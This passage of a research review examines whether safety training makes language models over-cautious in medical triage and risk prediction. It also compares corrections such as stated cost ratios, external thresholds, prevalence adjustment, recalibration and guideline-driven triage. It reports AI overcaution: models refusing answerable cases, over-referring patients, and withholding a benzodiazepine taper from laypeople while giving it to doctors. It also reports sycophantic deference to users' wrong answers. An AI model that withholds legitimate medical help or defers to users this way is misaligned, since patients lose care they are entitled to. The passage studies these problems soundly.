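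Vatanparvar and colleagues call this strictness desirable because the jury is more likely to flag a problem than to miss one. They used the jury only for evaluation, so its strictness matters to the over-alignment hypothesis only if developers use such graders in training. Even then, taking 0.95 points off every answer would not change g, which depends on the difference between two scores. To have an effect, the jury would have to be harsher on reassuring answers than on cautious ones, and the study doesn't report whether it was. The sample also favored conversations with very high or very low scores, so the gap may differ in ordinary ones.

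A scoring rule can favor caution more directly. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) tested a prompt that made models check whether they had enough evidence for a diagnosis. Its safety score counted declining to answer as safe, even when the case contained everything the model needed. On 330 such cases, the prompt cut correct diagnoses from 80.3% to 50.3% and raised abstentions from 12.7% to 46.4%. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 75% correct to 17%, while GPT-5.5 lost only two percentage points. A developer who trained a model on that safety score alone would reward it for declining to answer answerable cases.

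Reward models seem to penalize one common form of caution. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics questions, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. Putting the hedge before a correct answer reduced the models' accuracy in choosing it over an incorrect one by an average of 22.6%.

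*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar incentive in benchmarks, most of which score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. Both findings are evidence against the idea that training generally rewards hedging. They are less relevant to over-triage, because "Go to the emergency department now" is a direct answer. Fein and colleagues did not test whether reward models prefer it to "Rest at home and drink fluids" for a patient with a cold.

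### Cautious words without a question

The best evidence for the third step comes from Tran and colleagues, who measured how safety training changes the words a model produces from meaningless input. They started with a copy of Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023, and trained it first for helpfulness and then for safety. The safety stage used a public set of paired answers that people had ranked for harmlessness.

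The researchers then made 500 prompts out of random tokens and compared the scores behind the model's token probabilities before and after the safety stage. The scores of tokens that begin refusals, such as "Unfortunately", rose much more than those of other tokens. This would be unexpected if safety training had taught the model only to recognize harmful requests. The shift grew when they weakened the penalty for moving away from the original model.

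Tran and colleagues tested whether the shift occurred because the model had memorized the openings of refusals in its training data. They removed nearly 2,000 examples whose answers began that way and repeated the training. A similar shift still appeared. They conclude that safety training itself causes the bias, rather than particular phrases in the data. That may be too broad, because the remaining data could still contain refusals that opened with other words. But the result does show that deleting stock apologies does not fix the bias.

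Other research ties over-refusal to the content of the question. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that models were more likely to reject harmless questions whose meaning was close to phrases that trigger refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) found that when a model is trained to refuse a harmful request, it also learns to refuse requests it represents similarly. Harmless questions that sound harmful stayed close to harmful ones in the model's representations throughout training.

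Both effects can occur in the same model. A shift that appears on any input could affect the answer for every patient, whereas one that depends on resemblance to harmful requests should affect a question about overdoses far more than a list of blood-test results. The second kind of shift would therefore explain refusals better than inflated risk scores.

If a shift of the first kind raised the score of "HIGH" relative to "LOW" by b, it would multiply the odds of "HIGH" by e^b for every patient, which would look like poor calibration. But Tran and colleagues didn't test labels like these, and being more likely to write "Unfortunately" doesn't necessarily make a model more likely to predict diabetes.

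### More harm-averse than people

Training also seems to shift models' answers about values. In *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer 406 survey questions as particular kinds of people, then compared the answers with those of real respondents. The models portrayed people as kinder and more averse to harm than they are. The paper reports the shift in harm aversion for 17 of 18 models, but its results table shows it for 22 of 23.

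The models' average shift toward harm aversion was small, with a score of 0.569 on a measure where 0.5 means no difference from people. But the shift was hard to remove by prompting. Even when the researchers told three models to play selfish people who tolerate harm, the models' answers were no less harm-averse than the average person's.

Li and colleagues traced the bias to post-training by comparing Qwen2.5 models with and without instruction tuning. The tuned version had a higher average bias at four of five model sizes and a slightly lower one at the fifth. This compares models directly before and after tuning, but it combines all six kinds of benevolence. The tuned models had also learned both to follow instructions and to be safe, so the comparison can't show which part of the training was responsible.

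A harm-averse survey answer also expresses values rather than probabilities. If the shift carries over to medicine, it would most naturally raise the model's cost ratio without changing its estimate of risk. Two other results suggest prediction may be less affected than advice. The bias was smaller when models predicted what someone would choose than when they answered for themselves, and it shrank in all three models that the researchers tested with step-by-step reasoning turned on.

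### The missing clinical comparison

The most direct test would give a model the same clinical cases before and after safety training. There seems to be no published test of this kind for risk predictions or triage decisions. The closest health study, *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment* (2025), trained several models to prefer safe answers and measured refusals. After one round, Mistral-7B's refusal measure rose from 0.17 to 0.23 and its safety score from 0.56 to 0.60. Meditron-8B, a medical model that had often answered harmful requests, became much stricter. Safety training can therefore make a health assistant refuse more, as its designers intend.

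Studies outside medicine have compared language models' risk scores before and after instruction tuning, and the results depend on the question format. In *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024), the pretrained Llama 3 70B was slightly under-confident on multiple-choice questions, by 0.07 on average, while its instruction-tuned version was over-confident by 0.22. When the researchers asked for a number instead, the pretrained models were more over-confident than the tuned models, which were close to neutral. Over-confidence is also different from overestimating danger, because an over-confident model may estimate a true risk of 10% as 2%.

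Medical training also changes the kinds of risk in a model's answers. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) compared three medical models with their general counterparts. All six had similar overall risk scores, between 1.24 and 1.43 on a scale from 0 to 5. But each medical model gave patients less of at least one kind of risky content, such as doses, and some made more serious overconfident statements. Comparing a medical model with a general one therefore can't replace a test of safety training.

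*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) offers indirect evidence that safety behavior can make models withhold medical knowledge. Six models answered 60 clinical scenarios, some of which were asked in two versions, one from a doctor and one from a layperson. For actions where safety rules conflict with what the patient needs, answers to laypeople included the critical step 13.1 percentage points less often than answers to doctors. There was no significant difference for other actions. One strongly safety-trained model gave a schedule for tapering off benzodiazepines, sedatives that can be dangerous to stop suddenly, to a doctor but not to a patient.

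That pattern looks more like a learned rule about what to tell whom than a lack of knowledge. Still, Gringras designed the scenarios to create such conflicts, and some of the difference may be sensible, since a doctor can supervise the taper. The study is also about withholding help, a separate problem from predicting too much disease.

Safety training may not be necessary for over-prediction. In Lee and colleagues' hospital study, the pretrained model, Pythia-2.8B, was as poorly calibrated on deaths as the much newer Qwen3.5-9B. Safety training can't have caused Pythia's error, though it could still add to the errors of other models.

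### Rival explanations

Medical texts may teach models to expect disease. Exam cases and published case reports usually describe someone with something wrong, while most people with a headache or a cough don't have a dangerous illness. A model that doesn't adjust for the difference will inflate risk. If q is the share of dangerous cases in the texts and π is the share among real patients, and symptoms are equally informative in both, then the model multiplies the odds of danger by

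[q / (1 − q)] / [π / (1 − π)].

With q at 50% and π at 2%, the factor is 49, so a patient with a true risk of 2% gets an estimate of 50% even without safety training.

Lack of knowledge about local prevalence leads to the same error, even in a model trained on a balanced set of cases. Instruction tuning doesn't appear to make this problem worse. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models' knowledge of how characteristics are distributed in populations. In every model family, the tuned version did at least as well overall as the pretrained one, though scores fell on some individual tasks.

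Lee and colleagues' success in rescaling MedJev's predictions fits the prevalence explanation but doesn't settle it. Rescaling would work just as well if safety training had multiplied everyone's predicted odds by a constant.

The question itself can suggest an answer. Rewording it changed how often Zhan and colleagues' model predicted death, and *ReMedi* (2026) reports even larger swings for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

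| Task and prompt | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Death, direct answer | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| Death, step-by-step reasoning | 83.5% | 58.9% |
| Readmission, direct answer | 94.1% | 44.0% |
| Readmission, step-by-step reasoning | 99.2% | 3.1% |

Reasoning made the model much less likely to predict death and much more likely to predict readmission. The exact figures are doubtful, because the accuracy reported for the two death prompts implies that 49% of patients died under one prompt and 37% under the other. But the model's safety training was the same throughout, so it alone can't explain these changes. The same objection applies to models Zhang and Beheshti found leaning toward "error" in one language and away from it in another, and to models that underestimate risk in other tasks.

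Sycophancy could also produce caution, because people who ask about symptoms are often worried and a sycophantic model would tend to agree with them. Christophe and colleagues gave models medical exam questions and told them which wrong answer the user favored. DeepSeek V3.1 lost 4.2 percentage points of accuracy when an ordinary user made the suggestion and 19.8 when the user claimed to be a medical expert. GPT-OSS-120B lost only 0.3 and 1.6 points in the same two conditions.

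A sycophantic model should become less cautious with a patient who plays down the problem. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) warns that agreeable assistants may accept a patient's remark that their symptoms are "probably just stress". In PatientAgentBench, the weakest models sometimes withdrew a correct recommendation for more urgent care when the patient pushed back. Sycophancy therefore can't explain a lean toward caution that persists when the patient expresses no opinion.

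Training may also encourage needless referrals by discouraging questions. *PSEBench* (2026) tested whether models could decide which hospital incidents needed reporting. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 97.8% on complete reports to 66.5% on uncertain ones. The paper suggests, without testing this, that clinical instruction tuning penalizes requests for clarification and favors confident answers in a single turn. That would be an effect of training, but not of safety training. It is consistent with the results of Hua and colleagues, whose models over-triaged mostly when they recommended care before they had enough information.

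Finally, most prompts don't say how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, so the model must use a default. When Liu and colleagues told their four models that the two errors were equally bad, all four moved toward "LOW". From the reported shifts, the typical patient's odds of "HIGH" fell by 22% to 68%, depending on the model. Some of this drop may be a reaction to the extra wording rather than to its meaning. Yamin and colleagues found that the relative weight a model implicitly gave the two errors changed with its level of reasoning, although its training stayed the same.

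A model needs a default when a question doesn't say how to weigh missed emergencies against false alarms. This explanation only partly competes with over-alignment, because safety training is a plausible source of the default. Medical texts, which repeatedly warn doctors not to miss rare emergencies, are another.

### An experiment to separate the causes

A researcher could separate these explanations by training several versions of one model. A precedent outside medicine is *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), which compares models with and without safety behavior to isolate the downsides of that behavior.

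The experiment would start with an open pretrained model given instruction training for helpfulness only. One copy would get ordinary safety training. A second would get the same amount of further training on preferences unrelated to safety, such as writing style, to show the effect of extra training in general. A third would get safety training without any health examples. If the first copy became more cautious than the second, safety training would be the cause. If the third also became more cautious than the second, the caution must have spread from other topics, such as weapons or crime. If it didn't, the graders' medical judgments would be the likely source.

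Every version should then assess the same real patients with known outcomes. The researcher would ask for the probability and the decision in separate conversations and count refusals apart from both. An increase in the factor k, by which a model inflates the odds, would show that safety training distorts estimates of risk. An increase in the fitted cost ratio r would show that it changes how the model weighs errors. Changing one feature of the prompt at a time would test the rivals:

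| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Safety training | Caution rises after safety training but not after the same amount of other training |
| Texts full of disease | The pretrained model already overestimates risk, and later training changes this little |
| Suggestive questions | Caution falls or reverses when the question asks whether the patient is safe |
| Ignorance of prevalence | Stated risks move toward the true ones when the prompt gives the local rate |
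| Agreement with the user | Caution rises when the patient sounds worried and falls when the patient is dismissive |
| No stated cost ratio | Giving a ratio changes the decisions but not the stated risks |

Several of these results could occur together, and their sizes would then matter more than which ones appeared. A modest number of patients would be enough to detect a useful difference. Suppose a model assesses the same 1,000 patients, none of whom need care, before and after safety training. If it refers 100 more of them after training but stops referring 50 others, the false-positive rate rises by 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.6 to 7.4. Each kind of training would also need several runs from different random starting points, because two runs on the same data can produce somewhat different models.

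Training is the expensive part, but a researcher could already run a cheaper test with existing models. The Qwen2.5 pairs that Li and colleagues used are public, and the researcher could give both models in each pair the same patient records. The pretrained models might need example answers to keep to the format, and examples can themselves change predictions, so both models in a pair should get the same ones. This test couldn't separate the effects of safety training from those of instruction training, but it could show whether the overestimation was already there before either of them.

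## Correction by stating costs or moving the threshold

A hospital can correct a model's caution without retraining the model or knowing why it is cautious. The hospital can state in the prompt how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, apply its own threshold to the model's probabilities, or adjust those probabilities to match its patients' outcomes. Changing the prompt takes the least work, but some models barely respond to it.

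### Stating the cost ratio in the prompt

In their triage study, Yamin and colleagues added costs to the question of whether a patient should go to the emergency room now. One version gave a missed emergency a cost of 10 and an unnecessary visit a cost of 1, and told the model that it had training in decision analysis and should minimize expected cost. The study used seven ratios of the cost of a missed emergency to the cost of an unnecessary visit, ranging from 1:100 to 100:1.

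The researchers then compared each ratio in the prompt with the ratio implied by the model's decisions and the probabilities it had stated in separate conversations. GPT-5.4 followed the instructions closely, even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the two DeepSeek V4 models did so over most of the range, but only with reasoning on. With reasoning off, their implied ratios stayed high and hardly changed. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 shifted in the right direction at every level of reasoning, but too little, especially at extreme ratios such as 100:1.

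Another version of the prompt replaced the costs with the threshold they imply, such as "Decide YES (admit) if that probability is at least 0.09". The results were similar. Models with reasoning off generally kept a low threshold even when the prompt specified one as high as 0.91, so their main difficulty can't have been converting costs into a threshold.

In the study, GPT-5-mini with reasoning reportedly caught roughly 50% more emergencies without making more unnecessary referrals when given a cost ratio of 5:1 or 10:1. Lowering the threshold could do this by itself only if every patient between the old and new thresholds was an emergency. The baseline seems to be ChatGPT Health, which caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities allowed. Much of the gain may therefore come from replacing the product with the underlying model rather than from stating the costs.

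A model that follows the stated ratio exactly will still be too cautious if it overestimates the chance of an emergency, because it applies the ratio to its own risk estimates.

### Undershooting, overshooting and moving the wrong way

In the diagnosis study, published in May 2026, Yamin and colleagues found that models followed stated costs less reliably. They gave models a cost for a false positive, a false negative and a deferred diagnosis, then estimated how far the implied cost ratios had moved toward the requested ones. They measured this distance in doublings, so a move from 2:1 to 4:1 is halfway to a requested 8:1. They counted a move of 80% to 120% of the distance as on target.

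The ratios usually moved toward the target, but by widely varying amounts. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to reach the target. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was the most likely to fall short, Llama-4 Scout to overshoot, and DeepSeek-R1 to move away from the target. Even GPT-5 moved away from it in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25.0% with minimal reasoning. Some of these movements may be estimation errors, because several models had deferred for nearly every patient before the prompt stated any costs, which made their starting ratios hard to estimate.

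The researchers also predicted how much each cost prompt would reduce the total cost of errors if the model fully adopted the stated costs. The correlation between predicted and actual reductions was 0.56. It rose to 0.91 when they instead used the costs implied by the model's new decisions. They conclude that the actual reductions fell short mostly because models adopted the stated costs imperfectly. The higher correlation is partly built in, though, because the researchers estimated those costs from the same decisions whose results they were predicting.

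In another set of prompts, the researchers gave models a reference probability that the patient had the disease and said nothing about costs. Unexpectedly, the models then behaved as if deferring had a higher cost. If they had simply replaced their own estimates with the better one, their old cost ratios and the new probability should have predicted the improvement. However, the correlation between predicted and actual improvement was slightly negative, at −0.26. It was 0.75 when the researchers combined the new probability with the costs implied by the models' new decisions.

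A hospital that adds a risk score to a prompt may therefore change the model's willingness to commit as well as its estimate, and would need to measure the model's errors again. Adding a model's own earlier estimate to the prompt made its decisions more predictable, though not necessarily better. The share of decisions that fitted a single set of costs rose from 74.6% to 100% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, and from 61.3% to 85.0% for Llama.

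Stating costs also distorted some models' probabilities, as it did in the study of six small models. Llama's estimates typically differed by 0.10 between repeated questions without costs, but by 0.22 when the researchers added a cost function. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, the figures were 0.09 and 0.11.

### The mirror and coherence tests

Liu and colleagues designed stricter tests for their four open models, which labeled women's diabetes risk HIGH or LOW. They used 11 cost ratios, from 1:20 to 20:1, and three wordings. The original wording gave the cost of a false negative as a multiple of the cost of a false positive. In Variant A, missing a patient was N times as costly as flagging one who won't develop diabetes. In Variant B, a missed diagnosis was N times "more serious than an unnecessary alert".

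The mirror test checks whether a model responds to which error is costly, or just to a large number. Raising the cost of a miss from 2 to 20 times that of a false alarm should make HIGH more likely. Raising the cost of a false alarm from 2 to 20 times that of a miss should make HIGH less likely. A model passes if most patients' scores move the right way in both cases. The table shows the average factor by which the odds of HIGH changed for six of the 12 combinations of model and wording:

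| Model and wording | Miss becomes costlier (should exceed 1) | False alarm becomes costlier (should be below 1) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, original | 2.04 | 0.78 | pass |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, original | 1.58 | 0.51 | pass |
| Llama-3.1-70B, variant B | 0.87 | 0.80 | fail |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, variant B | 0.23 | 1.09 | fail |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 1.08 | 1.12 | fail |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, original | 1.31 | 1.31 | fail |

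Qwen-2.5-7B became more likely to answer HIGH by the same factor whichever error had the larger number. Qwen-2.5-32B passed with the original wording, but with variant B it became much less likely to answer HIGH when the penalty for a miss increased.

The coherence test uses all five ratios on each side, because a model could pass the mirror test and still respond erratically in between. For each patient, the test checks whether the scores for every pair of ratios are in the right order. Kendall's tau, ignoring ties, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Five ratios make 10 pairs, so eight right and two wrong give a tau of 0.6. A patient counts as coherent if tau is positive on both sides. With the original wording, 84.8% of patients were coherent for Qwen-2.5-32B and 77.7% for Llama-3.1-70B. No other combination exceeded 37.8%.

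Only those two combinations passed both tests. The count depends somewhat on the choice of ratios. When the mirror test compares 10 with 2 instead of 20 with 2, five combinations are over the majority line according to the published percentages, one of them with just 50.8% of patients on one side, but most combinations still fail. Neither test checks whether the response is large enough. If the odds of HIGH had risen in proportion to the cost ratio, they would have increased tenfold, but the best model's odds only doubled.

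Liu and colleagues also looked for the cost instruction inside the models. In the first 30 layers of Llama-3.1-70B, a probe identified with perfect accuracy whether the prompt had made misses or false alarms more costly, which is unsurprising because the two prompts are worded differently. If the model combined the number with the error it applies to, raising the cost of a miss and raising the cost of a false alarm should push its internal activations in opposite directions. Instead, 68% to 94% of the change in activations was common to both. Llama seems to have represented the larger number more strongly than the link between that number and a specific error.

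This internal evidence is correlational, because the researchers didn't alter the activations to see whether the answers would change. In the two larger models, scores tended to change more for patients for whom the model's activations shifted further in the direction associated with costly misses, with correlations of up to 0.73. In the two smaller models, the correlation was moderately negative.

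### Why the studies differ

Whether the models could reason before answering probably explains much of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues read their results from the probabilities of a single word, so their models couldn't work through the costs first. In the triage study, the weaker models also failed to follow the ratio when they answered without reasoning.

Reasoning isn't enough for the smallest models. Yamin and colleagues studied six models from two families, one with about 5 to 12 billion parameters and the other with 2 to 9 billion. When the models answered directly, the larger ones were hardly better at applying costs to their own probabilities. Step-by-step prompts made three of the models fairly coherent, but the others still made the wrong choice in 15% to 50% of cases. By contrast, GPT-5.4 followed the stated costs with minimal reasoning, so a capable enough model may not need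 to write out the calculation.

Wording matters as well. The triage prompt told models to minimize expected cost. The diagnosis prompt only asked for a decision "given this loss function", and Liu and colleagues' prompts stated the costs without explaining how to use them. Models followed the costs best in the triage study, which had the clearest instruction but also used the newest models. That study didn't test several paraphrases of the costs, so GPT-5.4's success may not extend to a hospital's own wording.

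The studies also required different kinds of answers. Going to the emergency room is an action, and whether it is right depends on costs. "High risk" can simply describe how likely diabetes is, in which case a model would be right to ignore the costs. That reading could justify answers that stayed the same, but not answers that shifted toward LOW when misses became costlier.

Finally, a hospital has to state both costs in the prompt. When Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both with irrelevant text, the six small models, answering directly, correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11% to 43% of cases. A model may make a decision without pointing out that a cost is missing.

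### Setting the threshold outside the model

A hospital can avoid these problems by using the model only for its probability and leaving the decision to ordinary software. The triage study suggests choosing the threshold from a modest sample of locally reviewed cases. In practice, that could work as follows:

1. Choose a cost ratio, for example that a missed emergency is five times as bad as an unnecessary referral.
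2. Collect a run of recent local cases, so that the mix of patients is realistic, and have clinicians determine which were emergencies.
3. Ask the model for the probability of an emergency in each case, in a separate conversation and without mentioning costs.
4. For every possible threshold, count the misses and false alarms. Multiply the misses by five, add the false alarms and choose the threshold with the lowest total.
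5. Check the result on cases that played no part in choosing the threshold.
6. For each new patient, have the software compare the model's probability with the threshold.

Here is an invented example with 500 cases, 50 of them emergencies:

| Threshold | Missed emergencies | False alarms | Total cost at 5:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 160 | 165 |
| 40% | 3 | 90 | 105 |
| 60% | 6 | 45 | 75 |
| 80% | 15 | 18 | 93 |

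The best of these thresholds is 60%, although the formula 1 / (1 + r) gives 16.7% for a ratio of 5:1, because the model in this example overstates risk. Of the 48 patients with stated probabilities between 40% and 60%, 3 (6%) had an emergency. Of the 36 between 60% and 80%, 9 (25%) did. The real risk therefore passes 16.7% at a stated probability of around 60%.

Moving the threshold works even when a model is poorly calibrated, because only the order of the patients matters. If a model doubles or halves everyone's odds, the best threshold changes by the same factor and the same patients end up above it.

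Moving the threshold can't correct the order in which a model ranks patients. If a model ranks an emergency patient below many less urgent ones, as ChatGPT Health seems to have done with the asthma patient, a threshold low enough to refer him would also refer all of them. A threshold also can't separate patients with the same number, which is a problem when a model gives most patients one of a few round numbers.

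Yamin and colleagues note that a hospital could instead convert the threshold back into a cost ratio and state that ratio in the prompt. In the example, a 60% threshold corresponds to a ratio of 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67:1. To make the model act as though a missed emergency were five times worse than an unnecessary referral, the prompt would have to tell it that the missed emergency is less serious. This would confuse anyone who read the prompt, and the method works only if the model follows ratios accurately.

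The sample needs enough emergencies to estimate the miss rate precisely. Missing 6 of 50 is a miss rate of 12%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 24%. The triage study's best thresholds are optimistic because the researchers chose them using the same cases on which they plotted the results, and the main analysis had only four distinct emergency vignettes.

A threshold also goes out of date when the share of emergencies changes. Suppose that emergencies fall from 10% of patients to 2%, while emergency and non-emergency cases look the same as before. In the example, the real risk for a patient at the 60% threshold falls from about 17% to about 3.5%, so keeping the old threshold leads to too many referrals.

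Further training can shift a model's probabilities, so that a threshold chosen earlier no longer fits. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026), a study outside medicine, compares decisions under an "inherited" threshold, chosen before the further training, with decisions under a "re-tuned" one. A hospital could make the same comparison after each update. If re-tuning restores the earlier performance, the update only shifted the probabilities. If it doesn't, the model may have become worse at ranking patients.

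### Correcting for prevalence

Adjusting the probabilities takes more work than choosing a threshold, but it gives doctors a number they can interpret and use with any cost ratio. The simplest adjustment corrects for how common the disease is:

new odds = old odds × (true prevalence odds / assumed prevalence odds).

This follows from Bayes' rule, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows for clinical scores. A patient's odds of disease are the starting odds, before any evidence about the patient is considered, multiplied by the strength of that evidence. The correction divides out the wrong starting odds and multiplies by the right ones, leaving the evidence unchanged.

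Suppose a hospital has calibrated a model on a group in which 35% have diabetes, as in Liu and colleagues' data, and wants to use it in a clinic where 10% do. The model gives a patient a 40% chance:

- The old odds are 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.667.
- The assumed prevalence odds are 0.35 / 0.65 = 0.538.
- The true prevalence odds are 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111.
- The new odds are 0.667 × 0.111 / 0.538 = 0.138.

Odds of 0.138 correspond to a probability of about 12%. At a cost ratio of 10:1, the threshold is 9.1%, so the patient still needs follow-up. At 5:1, the threshold is 16.7%, and the correction reverses the decision.

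The correction assumes that only prevalence differs between the two groups. *ARMD-Predict* (2026) used the correction to adapt a conventional model of antibiotic resistance to unfamiliar hospitals. It states that the features of resistant cases must have the same distribution at every hospital, and so must those of non-resistant cases. The assumption would fail for diabetes if one clinic saw mostly advanced cases and another mostly early ones. The correction also requires the model's probabilities to have been right for the original group.

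The assumed prevalence is a problem for an off-the-shelf language model because nobody fitted the model's probabilities to a particular group of patients. *ViSTA* (2026), a study of models that read clinical measurements over time, makes this point about its untuned models and warns that a preference for one answer can produce extreme probabilities.

The model's average prediction on a sample of cases can substitute for the assumed prevalence. Lee and colleagues' MedJev predicted an average risk of death of 31.2% when 2.6% of patients died. Treating 31.2% as the assumed prevalence means multiplying every patient's odds by about 0.06, which turns a stated 80% into about 19%. The corrected average won't be exactly 2.6%, because averaging probabilities isn't the same as averaging odds. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) solves this by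 searching for the multiplier that makes the average prediction equal the observed rate in a local pilot sample. For an outcome such as death within two years, the hospital has to wait for the results or use old records.

Estimating local prevalence from the model's own predictions avoids the wait but is riskier. The usual method corrects the predictions with a guess at the prevalence, averages them to get a better guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) tested this method on Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Across five nonmedical datasets, the method significantly reduced calibration error only on the two where the error was highest, by 2.7 and 1.8 percentage points. Recalibration with labeled cases helped far more.

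*Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) moved emotion classifiers between datasets and measured the extra squared error of the transferred probabilities. Correcting with known prevalences cut this error from 0.112 to 0.055, but estimating prevalence from predictions raised it to at least 0.122. The estimates may have failed because the datasets also differed in what they labeled as fear or anger, which breaks the assumption that only prevalence differs. A hospital that knows its own rates should use them rather than estimate them from a model's predictions.

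### Recalibrating on local outcomes

Multiplying everyone's odds by the same number can't fix a model's probabilities if they are right on average but too extreme. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* reports this problem in a system that combined a language model with conventional machine learning to predict appendicitis. Among children in Düsseldorf, the average prediction was nearly right, but the slope relating the real log-odds to the predicted ones was 0.51 instead of 1. With that slope and no other error, a predicted 90% corresponds to a real probability of about 76%, and a predicted 10% to about 24%.

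Platt scaling, or logistic recalibration, corrects both kinds of error by fitting two numbers, a and b, to patients with known outcomes:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds.

When b is 1, this is the prevalence correction. In the appendicitis study, recalibration reduced the average squared error of the probabilities from 0.118 to 0.046 in one group of children, but only from 0.150 to 0.140 in Düsseldorf. These figures may overstate the gains, because the researchers fitted and tested the correction on the same children.

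Lee and colleagues fitted their correction on separate training patients. It reduced MedJev's calibration error to 0.007 for death in hospital, 0.024 for readmission and 0.041 for admission from the emergency department, without changing the ranking. But corrections didn't transfer reliably between tasks. On one diagnostic benchmark, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.112. A hospital would therefore need a separate correction for each kind of prediction.

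Isotonic regression is more flexible and fits a rising staircase instead of a curve. It can follow an irregular pattern of errors, but all scores on the same step get the same probability. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), isotonic regression reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3, while Platt scaling kept them all. Having so few levels leaves few places to put a threshold.

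Better calibration can lead to worse decisions. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* tested corrections on predictions for sepsis, stomach cancer and leukemia, where the language models' raw probabilities clustered near 0 and 1. Platt scaling greatly improved calibration but compressed the probabilities into a narrow range. For stomach cancer and leukemia, this lowered the net benefit compared with no correction. Net benefit credits true alarms and subtracts false ones, weighted by their relative harm. Beta calibration, which fits a more flexible curve, gave the best results overall.

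Recalibrating a model's probabilities requires changing its decision threshold too. *Machine learning–optimized discharge timing in typhoid care* used a conventional model to find patients whose hospital stays could be shorter. Its average predicted probability was 71%, but only 18% of stays could be shortened. Platt scaling cut the calibration error from 0.53 to 0.05 but left every patient below the existing 50% threshold, so the number flagged fell from 1,055 to zero. The researchers called this clinically unacceptable and didn't use the correction.

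But a 50% threshold implies that sending a typhoid patient home too soon is as bad as keeping one too long. If the corrected probabilities are right and the hospital accepts that trade-off, it should flag nobody, because no patient is more likely than not to be ready to leave early. Sending a patient home too soon is probably worse, which would justify an even higher threshold. The model also ranked patients only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.59, and recalibration can't improve that.

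## Correction through guidelines and further training

Changing the threshold can't fix a model's poor ranking of patients. To reduce both misses and false alarms, developers have to change how the model reaches its answers. They have tried written guidelines, stricter prompts and further training. Some of these methods reduce both kinds of error, while others reduce one but increase the other.

### Following a nurse's guideline

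Nurses on medical phone lines usually work through written guidelines, which list yes/no questions for each complaint. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, describe a system that makes a language model do the same. It starts from the note that a nurse writes during the call:

1. The model extracts the patient's age, sex and reason for calling.
2. Software compares the note with the titles of 314 guidelines and shortlists 50, and the model picks one.
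3. The model answers every question in that guideline, such as whether the patient is vomiting blood. Anything the note doesn't mention counts as "no".
4. The software goes through the answers from the most urgent level to the least. The first "yes" sets the recommendation.

The model never chooses the urgency itself. Some questions also send the system to a more suitable guideline, where it answers a new set of questions.

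The researchers tested ALLMTS on 566 written cases with 14 possible recommendations, from calling an ambulance to care at home. They compared it with three other ways of using the same model, GPT-5.2:

| Method | Correct | Over-triage | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLMTS | 95% | 2% | 4% |
| Chosen guideline pasted into the prompt | 90% | 4% | 5% |
| Model with web search | 50% | 39% | 11% |
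| Model asked directly | 47% | 44% | 10% |

ALLMTS cut total errors from 53% to 5% compared with asking the model directly. Both over-triage and under-triage fell. The paper also cites over-triage of up to 50% without ALLMTS, but that figure comes from the web-search method on a subset of 50 cases, after the researchers converted its answers to a different urgency scale. On the same subset, ALLMTS made one error, which was not over-triage.

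Fine distinctions account for some of the direct model's over-triage. For example, the 14 recommendations separate phoning a doctor within 24 hours from seeing one within 24 hours. When the model chose from only five broad levels, its over-triage fell to 25% and its accuracy rose to 67%.

Pasting the guideline into the prompt and letting the model decide produced about nine tenths of the gain in accuracy.

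The test favors ALLMTS, though. Staff at LaGrange Medical Software, which owns the guidelines, wrote each case to test a particular question in them. A language model produced the first drafts, nurse editors revised them, and five triage nurses checked the results. The correct answer was the one the guideline gives, so "over-triage" here means more urgent care than the guideline recommends, not more than a real patient turned out to need. Janiszewski and colleagues acknowledge this circularity. They all work for Vstorm, which built ALLMTS as LaGrange's software partner. However, the five nurses chose the expected answer 94.4% of the time on the 50-case subset, which suggests specialists find the labels reasonable.

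ALLMTS did much worse on cases from elsewhere, with an accuracy of 41% on one set of 43 vignettes and 58% on another set of 37. In more than half of its errors on the first set, it gave no recommendation. Clinical experts judged that the vignettes contained too little detail to apply the guidelines without asking a further question. The researchers ran only ALLMTS on these full sets, so the results don't show whether it kept its advantage over the model alone.

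Treating unmentioned symptoms as absent could be dangerous with real callers. The models that Hua and colleagues tested over-triaged mostly when patients had given too little information. In that situation, ALLMTS would tend to overlook danger signs that nobody had asked about, which could replace over-triage with under-triage. Its developers are working on a version that asks questions.

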